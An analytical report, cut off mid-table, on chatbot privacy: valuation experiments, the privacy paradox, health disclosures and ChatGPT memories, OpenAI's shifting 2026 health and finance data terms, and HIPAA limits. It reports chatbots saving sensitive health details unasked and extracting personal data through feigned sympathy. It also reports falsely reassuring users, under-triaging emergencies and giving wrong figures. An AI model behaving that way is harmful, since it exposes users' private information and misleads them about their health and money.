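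The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. A woman holding the private card sees the swap as losing privacy, while a woman holding the named card sees it as losing $2. Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale, suggested a different explanation to the team. Sellers may ask a lot to show that their dignity is not for sale, and buyers may offer little or nothing in protest at having to pay for privacy at all.

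Acquisti and colleagues also estimated the average value of privacy by assuming that every woman who took the private card valued her privacy at exactly $2 and everyone else valued it at nothing. The average was $1.04 among those asked to sell and 19 cents among those asked to buy. The ratio is about 5.5, compared with an average of 2.9 in earlier studies of ordinary private goods. The assumption is crude, so the ratio is only a rough estimate. Grossklags and Acquisti (2007), in *When 25 Cents is too much*, had already compared what people would take for their information with what they would pay to protect it.

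People also want more for a coffee mug they own than they would pay for the same mug. This hardly matters for mugs, because anyone can look up the price. Data brokers trade in personal data, but the people it describes rarely take part in those sales. They usually hand over their data as part of another transaction, such as using a pharmacy's loyalty card, and never see a separate price for it.

Without a market price, the value of data depends on who is assumed to hold the rights to it at the start. Under opt-in, a chatbot company needs a user's permission to train on her chats, so the higher figure applies, which is what she would accept to give them up. Under opt-out, the company may train on them unless she acts to stop it, so the lower figure applies, which is what she would pay to protect them. A regulator who concludes that data is worth little because few people pay to protect it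 is assuming that the company had the right to it from the start.

Acquisti and colleagues suggest that people who feel they have little privacy value it less, accept offers for their data more readily, and so end up with even less privacy. Facebook's decision to recommend public posts could have had this effect. If the norm of privacy fades this way, defenders of the post-privacy position cannot easily claim that people chose to give it up.

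The experiment had low stakes, only women took part, and only the researchers would see the purchases. They recorded eight purchases at Victoria's Secret, all made with the named card, so these customers did not seem to mind much having their names linked to a lingerie shop. We can't safely infer from this what the same women would want for their medical records.

### Bitcoin and pizza

In 2014 a student project offered every undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $100 in bitcoin, and 3,108 students completed the sign-up. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first version 2017) reports an experiment built into that sign-up. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered a random half of the students a free pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share of students who protected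 their friends by entering invalid addresses.

The students also chose a digital wallet, the software that holds the bitcoin. The wallets differed in how much they revealed to companies, the public and the government. They appeared on the screen in random order, and this small difference affected which one students picked, often against their stated preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information had a similar effect. Telling students more about the trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to those preferences.

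MIT undergraduates probably know more about computers than most people, so ignorance is unlikely to explain all of these results. A more charitable reading of the pizza result is that a student's address is easy to find in a university directory, so the friends lost little. Even so, the students traded other people's data for pizza, which breaches the condition that a deal should not burden anyone outside it. The result on information suggests that clearer terms may not be enough, since many people who know the terms seem to ignore them.

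### Whether there is a paradox

Researchers call the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do the privacy paradox. Solove found more than 8,000 Google Scholar results for the phrase when writing *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021). Some commentators conclude that people's behaviour shows what they really value and that their statements count for little. Paul Rubin and Thomas Lenard argued in 2002 that American consumers did not want more privacy regulation, since they would otherwise have asked for more privacy and used the protection already on offer. Others reply that companies distort behaviour through defaults and design, so it reveals very little about what people value.

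Solove thinks the privacy paradox rests on a mistake, because disclosing a fact is a decision about risk in one setting, while telling a pollster that privacy matters expresses a general view. A woman who uploads her cholesterol results has judged that the help is worth the risk as she understands it, but she may still care about medical privacy. Nor would the sum she would accept for the results show what privacy is worth, since people can value the right to demonstrate without ever using it.

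This argument can be pushed too far. It is reasonable to doubt someone who says that privacy is very important to her but gives it up hundreds of times, even when keeping it would be free. A fairer test is what people do when the choice is clear. Svirsky (2018), in *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, asked participants online whether they would share their Facebook profiles in exchange for a higher payment. Many refused when they could see the trade-off. Fewer protected their profiles when they first had to click to find out which option was private, although the click was free. Some people apparently care about privacy but prefer not to know whether they are giving it up.

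In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) draws on an online field experiment to offer another explanation for the apparent inconsistency, which he attributes to structural uncertainty about risk. Unlike a roulette player, who can work out the odds, a person uploading a bank statement doesn't know how likely a leak is or what someone could do with the statement in ten years. People facing this uncertainty may well act differently from one day to the next without having changed their minds about privacy.

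Solove denies that the experiments justify less regulation, but he also thinks that giving people more settings to manage will fail, because the task is vast and never ends. He would rather have the law regulate how organisations use, store and pass on data. The Stanford audit of chatbot policies supports his practical objection to relying on settings.

### Health data in 179,057 conversations

The experiments dealt with small sums and fairly harmless data, but people tell chatbots much more. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The users exported them in February 2026 and donated them through Clickworker, a website for small paid jobs. The researchers used software to remove names and other identifiers, then had a language model on their own computers classify each conversation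 by the most sensitive health information in it. They checked 200 of the classifications by hand and judged 188 correct.

The model classified 21.31 per cent of the 179,057 conversations as containing personal health data, a very broad category. In about 40 per cent of these conversations, the most sensitive item was an age, sex or occupation given as background. In another quarter, it was a habit such as diet, sleep or exercise. It was a symptom in 16 per cent and a stigmatised condition, such as HIV, addiction or mental illness, in 8 per cent. Symptoms and stigmatised conditions together were therefore the most sensitive item in about one in twenty of all conversations. At that rate, a user with 75 conversations, the median in the sample, would have had about four such conversations.

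Even this may be slightly too high, because Zaman and Hoque told the model to assume that anyone who mentioned a symptom, a drug or a lab result was describing themselves unless they said otherwise. A nursing student's homework could therefore count as a disclosure.

A third of the Brazilian conversations contained health data, compared with fewer than a fifth in each of the other countries. Zaman and Hoque suggest, but did not test, that Brazilians turn to ChatGPT because of long waits in the public health system, while Pakistanis tend to keep health matters within the family. If they are right, what people disclose depends heavily on whether they can see a doctor, and counting disclosures is a poor way to measure how much they care about privacy.

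### How a cough becomes a trait

Zaman and Hoque also examined 7,051 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 766 of these users. They searched the message just before each memory for a command such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi or Urdu, allowing for misspellings. They found one in only 4.64 per cent of cases. ChatGPT had saved the rest without an explicit request, although this method would miss unusually phrased requests.

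Details that ChatGPT saved without a request were not necessarily saved without permission, since users could switch memory off and OpenAI had said on a help page that ChatGPT might save details unasked. But OpenAI had also said that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless asked. Zaman and Hoque nevertheless found 135 memories about stigmatised conditions, and one of their examples concerns treatment for opioid addiction.

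Suppose a man writes one evening that he has had a dry cough and a slight fever since Tuesday, and asks whether he should see a doctor. ChatGPT answers and saves a note. Zaman and Hoque print an anonymised example of such a note, in which the user "experiences a persistent dry cough", with a fever in the evenings and breathlessness when walking. The note gives no date and omits the question that prompted it. Two months later the man has recovered, but ChatGPT may still draw on his note when he asks about travel insurance, and anyone who opens his account could take him for a chronic patient. In Nissenbaum's terms, the transmission principle has changed, because he shared his symptoms to get advice that night and the service kept them for whatever he might ask later.

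The notes can also combine facts that the user would not normally put together. Another example records a person's age, teaching job, city and typhoid treatment in a single sentence, and most of that teacher's colleagues could identify them from it without a name.

Zaman and Hoque's examples show that passing symptoms can become lasting traits in ChatGPT's memories, but they did not count how often this happened. Symptoms were the main disclosure in 16 per cent of the health conversations but only 4 per cent of the health memories, so ChatGPT seems to have left most of them out. Their figure for health data in memories is also unreliable. The model labelled 41 per cent of the memories as health disclosures, yet it gave more than half of those the lowest risk score, which was meant only for text without personal health data. Going by the scores, the share is about 18 per cent.

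OpenAI has since replaced this system. By September 2026, ChatGPT by default showed users a summary of what it remembered instead of the individual entries, and Zaman and Hoque could no longer find memories in the file that users export. Users who don't switch back to the older version will find it harder to check whether the cough is still stored, and they can't withdraw a fact if they don't know the company has kept it.

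Chat logs are the best evidence of what people type, but weaker evidence of a norm, partly because people who will donate their whole history to strangers are probably less worried about privacy than other people. The logs also don't record what users thought would happen to their words.

### What users reveal without typing it

A conversation can also expose facts that the user never mentions. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, measured how much a model could work out from a single chat. They simulated the conversations using 240 profiles from a national American health survey, with one model playing each person and a second acting as an ordinary chatbot. They told the first model to treat personal information as private and to be vague about anything sensitive. A third model then read each conversation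 and guessed 21 facts about the person, with up to three guesses for each.

The first guesses alone recovered 33 per cent of the average profile, and all three guesses together recovered 41 per cent, or seven to eight facts out of 21. In the worst case, a reader could have learned that the user was a 43-year-old medical practitioner who lived with her child and had diagnoses of anxiety and depression. Longer conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones, and the more distressed characters were no more exposed than the others.

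In 239 of the 240 conversations, the model correctly inferred at least one sensitive fact about mental health. This is not very surprising, since someone who asks a chatbot for emotional support has already given a strong hint. Wang and colleagues also compared these simulated chats with transcripts of real counselling and found about nine facts in each. But the simulated users revealed the severity of their depression about three times as often as real clients did, and their age and sex much less often.

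The people in this study were not real, so it provides no evidence about what people are willing to share. It does make it harder to infer consent from what they share in practice. A user may have decided to talk about a bad week at work without deciding to reveal her occupation or diagnosis.

### Why people confide in a chatbot

Interviews are better for finding out what users think they are doing. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who already used general chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. All gave interviews, and eight also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had begun with practical tasks, such as drafting emails, and drifted into personal matters without noticing. One could not afford $200 for therapy, or even an online service's reduced rate. Others had friends but did not want to burden them, or felt judged whenever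 they spoke to a person.

Many of these users knew the company might use what they wrote, and carried on. One woman reasoned that if companies were going to use her data anyway, she might as well get some advantage from it. People who knew more about data practices were not reliably more worried or careful. Several had chosen Claude over ChatGPT because of the privacy terms Anthropic offered at the time, but a company can change such terms, as Anthropic did in August 2025. Vecchione and colleagues argue that continued use should not count as evidence of trust or acceptance, because these users had so few other places to go. They lacked the real alternative that a fair bargain requires.

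In *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) heard similar reasons from 20 people in the United Kingdom with mental health conditions. Participants liked getting immediate answers and deciding how quickly to open up. They used chatbots for everyday worries and loneliness but thought them inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts. They also frequently took their own steps to protect their privacy, which suggests they still cared about it.

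Both samples are small, and neither can show how common these attitudes are. Vecchione's team also acknowledges that it began the work believing current regulation was inadequate. But the interviews include the users' own reasons, which a log leaves out.

A chatbot's manner can lead users to reveal more than they intended. Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) had 239 people talk to an animated interviewer. Some believed a person was controlling it, and the rest believed it was automated. The second group was less afraid of disclosing things and showed sadness more openly. Xiao Zhan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots, some of which they had instructed to collect personal information. The most effective of these offered sympathy and stories in return. They obtained more than an ordinary chatbot did, and users considered them less of a privacy risk than chatbots that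 simply asked for the information. Companies that make their assistants warm to please users may therefore get more personal data, even if they don't intend to.

*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) tested ways to help people reveal less to a chatbot. The chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, which candidates have reason to be discreet about. One group could not change their answers afterwards, a second could edit them freely, and a third received AI suggestions for masking names, ages and places. The suggestions significantly reduced identifying details without making the answers less useful. People who edited without help sometimes added new disclosures. All three groups reported a similar sense of control over their privacy, even though only the third had AI help.

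### What people tell pollsters

In May 2023 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,101 American adults. Of those who had heard of AI, 70 per cent had little or no trust in companies to use it responsibly in their products. Of all respondents, 56 per cent said they frequently agreed to privacy policies without reading them, and 61 per cent doubted that anything they did to manage their privacy would make much difference. In a Pew survey in early 2025, 34 per cent of adults said they had used ChatGPT, about twice the share in 2023.

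Polls give some support to the post-privacy position. Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025. People seem to grow more comfortable with these services as they use them without obvious harm. But people can trust a company to handle their data responsibly and still care what it does with the data, just as a patient who trusts her doctor expects him to keep what she tells him confidential.

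People's willingness to share data also depends on who receives it. In a 2018 survey of about 4,000 American adults by the investment firm Rock Health, 72 per cent were willing to share health data with their doctor and 11 per cent with a technology company. When the consultancy McKinsey asked 1,000 North American consumers in 2020 which industries they trusted to protect their data, health care and financial services ranked highest, at 44 per cent each. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and opinions have probably softened since, but people who now upload their lab results to OpenAI are doing something most respondents in 2018 said they would not do.

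Answering a poll has no consequences for respondents, and a question about "companies" may make them think of a scandal in the news rather than the apps they use. Questions about particular uses come closer to the norms people hold. Kirsten Martin and Helen Nissenbaum (2016) gave people short descriptions of who received a piece of information and how they used it, and asked whether this met their expectations of privacy. The recipient and the use strongly affected the answers, often more than the type of information did. Even respondents classed as unconcerned about privacy on an older polling scale objected to some of the uses. Someone can honestly tell a pollster that she isn't concerned about privacy and still be angry when a shop sells her purchase history.

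## Medical records in ChatGPT and how the terms changed during 2026

By January 2026 more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). They typed in symptoms or uploaded lab reports one at a time. That month OpenAI began letting a small group of testers connect their hospital and clinic records so ChatGPT could look up the details itself. On 23 July it started opening the feature to all adults in the United States. During the year OpenAI also changed where ChatGPT could use the records, when it had to ask permission, and whether OpenAI could train on the conversations that followed.

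### From the clinic to the chatbot

According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, users connect their medical records by searching for their hospital or clinic in ChatGPT, signing in to its patient portal and agreeing to share the records. OpenAI reaches the portals through b.well, a company that links American providers' records in one network. Users can also connect One Medical, a chain of clinics owned by Amazon, and Function Health, which sells blood tests. ChatGPT can read data from fitness apps and smartwatches through Apple Health or Android's Health Connect.

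She then checks a list of her conditions and medicines, since a record may still list a drug she stopped taking years ago. She can also add illnesses in her family, which is useful because high cholesterol at 35 is more worrying if her father had a heart attack at 45. But this also gives OpenAI information about her father's health without his consent.

ChatGPT can now use a user's connected medical records in any conversation where they seem relevant, such as when she wants a lab result explained or a restaurant that suits her allergy. It can also message her first when a new record arrives or her phone data shows a new trend. Connecting an account therefore gives continuing permission. She may agree in August with a cholesterol test in mind, and ChatGPT can receive a biopsy result in March without her making another decision.

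ChatGPT does not create memories directly from synced medical records, but it can create them from conversations that use the records. The difference may be small in practice. If a user asks whether her latest cholesterol result is worse than the last one, the reply will probably contain both figures, and ChatGPT may then save a note that she has high cholesterol.

If a user disconnects a hospital, OpenAI deletes the synced copy of their records within 30 days, but it keeps any conversation that quoted from the copy until the user deletes that too. Since October, users have been able to lock a chat behind a PIN, but according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, locking does not affect how long the company keeps the chat or whether it may train on it. Users can withdraw most of what they shared, but they have to find it first. The Health page helps by listing past health conversations, though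 a user may not think to look for an allergy in a chat about restaurants.

### The terms in January, July and November

In January OpenAI kept health conversations, files and memories in a separate space. ChatGPT could use context from the user's other chats there, but OpenAI promised that health information would "never flow back" into them. It also promised not to train on anything in the space. OpenAI repeated the training promise in several answers on its help page at the time, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, but in one answer it said only that it did not train on the data "by default".

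OpenAI gave up the separate space in July. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), it explained that among people with access, more than 70 per cent of health-related conversations had taken place outside that space. This is a sensible reason, since someone planning dinner is unlikely to move to another part of the app because of an allergy. As a new safeguard, ChatGPT would ask before using connected records, and the user could allow it once or always. OpenAI also promised not to train on conversations that used the records, whatever the user's general training setting. The testers' old chats stayed in a separate project with the original isolation, so OpenAI kept its January promise for the information collected under that promise.

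On 14 September OpenAI changed the permission for new connections. Unless users have changed their general settings, ChatGPT now uses their records without asking, except for sensitive actions such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI pointed out that more than 70 per cent of Health users had already chosen to allow this. That is better evidence of what people want than most figures about defaults, because these users had changed the default. Still, some of them may have done so just to stop the questions. The other users, up to three in ten, had not made that choice, and people like them now have to find the setting if they want ChatGPT to ask first.

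| | From 7 January | From 23 July | Since 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use records | Only in the Health space | Any chat | Any chat, and "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents |
| Permission for each use | Not needed inside the space | Asked by default | Not asked by default for low-risk uses (new connections since 14 September) |
| Memories from health chats | Stay in the Health space | Can carry over to other chats | Can carry over to other chats |
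| Training on synced records | No | No | No |
| Training on chats that use the records | No | No, whatever the setting | Yes, if the user's training setting is on |
| Use of those chats to target ads | No | No | Not ruled out in the health terms |

### A promise withdrawn

On 3 November the help page still included the July promise about training. On 19 November OpenAI updated its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) to let it use conversations that reference connected records, "and content derived from it", to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. By 1 December the help page had the new rule too. The only reason OpenAI gives in the notice is "To help make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant". Neither document mentions the earlier promise.

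OpenAI still does not train on the synced records themselves, but it may train on ChatGPT's replies about them. Suppose the woman's hospital record shows a total cholesterol of 260. If she asks ChatGPT a single question about it and the reply reads "your cholesterol is 260", OpenAI may train on that reply.

The new rule is an opt-out, because the training setting is on by default for personal accounts. Together with the September change, this means a user who has just connected her records and changed no settings can ask for a restaurant recommendation and get a reply that takes account of her coeliac disease, and OpenAI can use that conversation for training. Nobody has asked her about that use of her records, and she may not know that ChatGPT consulted them.

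People who connected their records between July and November have a stronger complaint. OpenAI had told them that the training setting did not affect their medical conversations, so leaving it on can't count as agreement to training on them. The notice does not make clear whether the rule covers conversations they had before 19 November. In 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrites its terms to allow AI training on data it already holds.

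OpenAI could fairly reply that the July rule was inconsistent. A cholesterol figure typed into an ordinary chat was already subject to the general training setting, and it is hard to see why the same figure should have more protection because it came from a hospital. Real conversations probably help OpenAI find mistakes in medical answers, which benefits people who cannot afford a doctor. OpenAI also says that it trains its models not to retain personal information from chats. But these are reasons to ask people for their conversations, which OpenAI could have done with a screen at the next login. The notice says only that OpenAI "may" send an email or notification about material changes. By the standard of known and stable terms, this is the clearest failure in the product's first year.

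The wording on advertising became narrower too. In July OpenAI ruled out using either the records or conversations about them to target ads. In its November notice, it ruled this out only for the synced data. The change may be careless drafting. When OpenAI announced its plans for ads in January, it also said they would not appear near sensitive subjects such as health. But users on the Free and Go plans, which carry ads, no longer have an explicit promise that covers conversations about their records.

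Users can opt out of the training by turning off "Improve the model for everyone". *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, reports that some people on a discussion forum in September found the setting back on after an app update or a change of plan. These complaints are unconfirmed, and OpenAI says it respects opt-outs, but they matter more now that the same setting controls training on medical conversations. OpenAI also does not train on temporary chats. Since August, users have been able to let these chats draw on their plugins, including Health, so a temporary chat appears to be the most private way to ask about a connected record.

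### Where HIPAA stops

HIPAA regulates certain organisations that hold medical information, and it does not cover the same information when others hold it. It binds health insurers, the clearing houses that process claims, and doctors and hospitals that bill electronically. It also binds their contractors, such as a company that stores a hospital's records, and these contractors must sign an agreement to protect the data.

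This chain ends when a patient moves the record herself. HIPAA gives her the right to get a copy or have one sent to an app she chooses, and federal rules that followed the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 discourage hospitals from refusing. The app receives the record on her behalf, not as the hospital's contractor, so it has no duties under HIPAA. The hospital must still protect its own copy, so different rules apply to the two copies.

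OpenAI agrees with this reading, writing on its help page that HIPAA "does not apply to consumer health products like ChatGPT Health". It also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare to hospitals and insurers, and signs HIPAA agreements for that product. HIPAA would bind OpenAI if the woman's clinic entered her results there. If she connects them to her own account, she is protected by OpenAI's promises, the general ban on deceiving consumers, and whatever her state provides. Washington and Nevada, for example, have passed laws on health data outside hospitals.

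OpenAI cites its own safeguards as the reason to trust it. It encrypts connected health information more heavily than other chats, lets users choose which accounts to connect, and says it does not sell their data. It also pays people to test whether they can trick ChatGPT into passing health information to another app.

Two American privacy organisations objected as soon as the product appeared in January. In The Record's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) pointed out that only OpenAI's own promises bound it and that it could change its terms at any time. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that the separation between health data and ChatGPT's other memories had to be "airtight", especially as OpenAI was moving into advertising. OpenAI ended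 that separation within seven months and its promise on training within eleven. It has not sold the data or trained on the synced records, but it has changed its terms, as Geoghegan said it could.

She also said that sharing records with ChatGPT would remove their HIPAA protection, but only the shared copy loses it. HIPAA also protects less than many patients suppose. Hospitals may use records without consent for treatment, billing and their own administration, sell them once they have removed the identifying details, and give them to the police under a court order and in some other cases. A patient who shares a copy mainly loses a legal limit on new uses of it. A hospital generally needs the patient's written permission to use a record for marketing or to sell it with the patient's name attached, and it cannot remove that requirement by changing its own terms.

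Crawford also asked how OpenAI would handle police requests, such as one about an abortion in a state that bans it. Like OpenAI's general policy, the November notice lets the company disclose data if it believes in good faith that the law requires it. The notice does not commit OpenAI to telling the user. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* notes that lawyers in civil cases can also demand health chats, just as news organisations obtained millions of ChatGPT logs in a copyright case.

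OpenAI has never offered the product in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Under the GDPR, companies usually need a person's explicit consent to use their health data, and a training setting that is on by default would probably not count as consent.

### How good the advice is

By July, OpenAI said that more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. These people want the help and may have trouble getting it elsewhere, but the figure doesn't measure how good the answers are. Axios quotes the technology writer Anil Dash, who thought giving medical information to a chatbot was a bad idea but still called ChatGPT far more accessible than the health care most people can afford.

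Connected records can supply what patients forget to mention. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, describes an example that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, gave reporters at the product's launch. While she was in hospital, a doctor prescribed an antibiotic, and ChatGPT, which had her medical history, warned that the drug could bring back a serious infection she had had years before. Connected records could prevent this kind of mistake, but this is one story from an executive selling the product. The July announcement includes a similar story from a user and gives no figures for how much the records improved the answers.

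Independent researchers have tested the advice, though mostly without connected records. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), at Mount Sinai in New York, examined ChatGPT Health soon after its launch. They wrote 60 cases in 21 areas of medicine, and doctors judged how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers varied details such as the patient's sex and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, which gave 960 answers. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in 52 per cent of answers about emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the doctors had. It sometimes advised patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two.

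Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026), at the University of Oxford, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked what was probably wrong and what to do. Some had a chatbot to help them, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, which was no better than the group without them. This was partly because people left out important details when they described the problem to the chatbot.

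That result is probably the best independent argument for connecting records, because ChatGPT could then find some of the missing details itself. But the records would not include a pain that began this morning, and people can still misread a good answer. Both studies also tested models that OpenAI has since replaced. In June, OpenAI reported in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model for free users, was substantially better at recognising when someone needs urgent care, and it has released stronger models since. Current versions would very likely do better on the same cases. Hundreds of doctors helped develop the tests OpenAI uses to measure this progress, but OpenAI still designs the tests of its own product and reports the results.

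*If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* (Austria, 2026) describes the case of Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida who spent weeks asking ChatGPT about his symptoms. On 13 July 2025 he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the arteries in the lungs usually caused by a blood clot. He survived, but says he lost his job, his ministry and his home. According to his complaint, ChatGPT described a new tenderness as "not something dangerous" and wrote that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail". He sued OpenAI on 22 July 2026, the day before it opened Health to the whole country. His lawyers want the court to halt OpenAI's health products until independent auditors examine them.

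These are allegations, and a complaint contains the worst lines from weeks of conversation. Winters used an earlier version of ChatGPT with no connected records, so his case is not evidence about the current product. His records might have shown a risk of clots, if he had one, but they would not have included a new tenderness. He describes false reassurance in language fitted to his faith, which suggests that a chatbot can sound more trustworthy as it learns more about a person without becoming more accurate.

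Austria worries that ChatGPT now gives unsolicited health suggestions, which can sound complete even when the records behind them are not. A patient may have connected one hospital's records and forgotten another's, and the missing records may include her allergy diagnosis. Austria wants chatbots to disclose what they based an answer on. ChatGPT can cite the records it uses, but the citations don't show which records are missing.

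### What other companies offer

Someone who dislikes OpenAI's terms can ask ChatGPT health questions without connecting any data, or take her records to another company. Anthropic let paying American users connect medical records and phone data to Claude in January 2026, a few days after OpenAI's announcement. Users had to opt in, and Anthropic said it would not train on their health data. Microsoft followed in March with Copilot Health, which kept health conversations separate from the rest of its Copilot chatbot and excluded them from training.

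Both sets of launch terms are stricter on training than OpenAI's current ones, which suggests that a company can run such a service without training on the conversations. But OpenAI's January terms were about as strict. A careful customer comparing the products in the spring would have had little reason to avoid ChatGPT on these grounds, and that comparison would have been out of date by the end of November. She can connect the same hospital to a different chatbot, but she can't take back whatever OpenAI has already used for training.

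Switching chatbots may not change every company that handles the records. According to Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected*, b.well also supplies Google's health AI work and Perplexity's health product.

In January 2026 One Medical gave its members an AI assistant that can answer questions from their medical records. One Medical is a health care provider, so HIPAA applies to what it does with those records. Its patients can also connect the same records to ChatGPT, where HIPAA does not apply. However, a One Medical membership costs money, and the people who rely most on ChatGPT for medical advice may be those without a clinic.

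## Bank accounts connected to ChatGPT

On 15 May 2026, OpenAI began letting American Pro subscribers connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial plans. Plus subscribers got the feature on 25 June, and OpenAI has since opened it to the Free and Go plans. A person's purchases can reveal much of what is in their medical file, but OpenAI has promised less protection for purchase records than for medical records.

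### From the bank to the model

OpenAI connects to bank accounts through Plaid, an American company that links apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions. A customer first picks her bank in Plaid's window. Most large banks have her sign in on their own page, then give Plaid a digital key to the accounts she selected. Some smaller banks have no such system, so their customers type their passwords into Plaid's form.

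Plaid then fetches the data and interprets it, since bank entries are often cryptic strings of capitals and numbers. In *What ChatGPT’s new experience signals for digital finance*, Plaid's chief technology officer, Robinson (2026), describes a model that identifies the merchant in each entry and which deposits are income. Plaid trained the model on "de-identified" data from across its network, which may include data from people who once linked a budgeting app. Removing names from such data gives limited protection. In 2015 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined three months of card records for 1.1 million people, without names, and found that the shop and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90 per cent of them.

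OpenAI stores a copy of the customer's account data, sorts it into categories for a dashboard and keeps updating it. When she asks a question in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT can look up her balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not her full account numbers. She can also connect her credit report through the credit bureau Experian, which sends an update every month.

According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, the feature cannot move money, pay bills, make trades, open or close accounts, or file taxes. This removes the worst risk, that someone could empty an account through the connection. These limits don't apply to plugins from other companies, some of which can place trades.

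Plaid has been sued over consent before. In 2022 a US court approved a $58 million settlement with people who accused it of collecting more data than their apps needed and of using login screens that looked like their banks' own. Plaid denied wrongdoing.

### Deletion and training

As with medical records, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days after a user disconnects an account, but keeps her past conversations until she deletes them. Plaid deletes the data it holds for that connection in the same period, though it may keep some information where the law allows. Her "financial memories" about goals and obligations and any tax documents she uploaded for an estimate also stay until she deletes them. To withdraw completely, she therefore has to disconnect the account and delete her conversations, financial memories and tax documents.

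ChatGPT can't use connected bank accounts in temporary chats, so users can't ask about their accounts in the one kind of chat that OpenAI never trains on.

Conversations about connected accounts follow the user's general training setting, which is on by default. OpenAI has kept this rule since launch, so the terms have been more stable than those for health conversations, but they protect users less. OpenAI promises not to train on synced medical records, but neither the announcement nor the help page makes that promise for synced transactions. Neither document rules out using finance chats to choose advertisements.

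### Checking the advice

OpenAI's launch announcement shows what the connection adds by comparing two replies to a request for help with saving a little more. Without access to the user's accounts, ChatGPT suggests eating out less and cancelling subscriptions. With access, it sets monthly limits based on the user's spending from 1 February to 9 May and promises savings of about $705 a month.

The second reply looks much more useful, but its arithmetic is wrong. Those 98 days are a little over three months, so readers can easily work out the user's monthly spending and how much each limit would save.

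| Category | Spent in 98 days | Monthly average | Proposed monthly limit | Actual saving | Saving in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining | $1,620 | $503 | $450 | $53 | $200 |
| Shopping | $1,250 | $388 | $300 | $88 | $200 |
| Transport | $1,450 | $450 | $400 | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries | $2,150 | $667 | about $597 | $70 | $125 |
| Subscriptions | $420 | $130 | about $100 | $30 | $30 |
| Total | | | | $291 | $705 |

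The plan would save less than half the stated amount unless the user's spending was rising. ChatGPT also recommends automatically transferring $500 a month into savings. A user who followed both recommendations would be about $200 short every month and might cover the difference with a credit card. Because the figures come from a realistic bank history, the mistake is harder to notice than it would be in a vague tip.

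OpenAI's other evidence is a benchmark it built with more than 50 finance professionals. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model for finance at launch, scored 79 out of 100, and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. The score combines the accuracy of the answers with the experts' view of their quality, so a score of 79 does not mean that 79 per cent of answers were right. Plaid reports that 64 per cent of people who had used AI for their finances thought it had made them better at evaluating financial products, but this measures their confidence rather than their ability.

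Outside tests have mostly covered general questions. In November 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 everyday questions, some of them about money, to six AI tools, and ChatGPT scored 64 per cent. When asked how to invest a £25,000 tax-free savings allowance, it did not point out that the allowance was £20,000. OpenAI's models have improved considerably since then and would probably catch both that error and the one in the savings plan. For someone who can't afford an adviser, even imperfect help finding a forgotten subscription or an expensive debt may be worth having.

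OpenAI also hopes ChatGPT will help users act on its answers. Its announcement describes a user who gets a credit card recommendation and then applies for the card inside ChatGPT, with the help of the software company Intuit. Access to a user's debts could help an assistant recommend a suitable card, but it could just as easily help sell her one she doesn't need. ChatGPT is not a fiduciary, so it has no legal duty to put her interests first.

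### Ten entries on a bank statement

Suppose a woman in Ohio connects her current account, and these ten entries appear in one fortnight.

| Entry | Amount | What it suggests on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Salary from a school district | +$1,940 | Where she works and what she earns |
| Transfer to Daniel, "half of rent" | −$800 | She lives with someone |
| Donation to an Islamic centre | −$40 | Her religion, or a friend's appeal |
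| Halal butcher | −$58 | Her religion, or a good butcher |
| Fertility clinic | −$50 | She wants a child |
| Pharmacy, the same sum as last month | −$15 | A repeat prescription |
| Family lawyer, consultation | −$200 | A divorce, a will or an adoption |
| Apartment application fee | −$45 | She plans to move |
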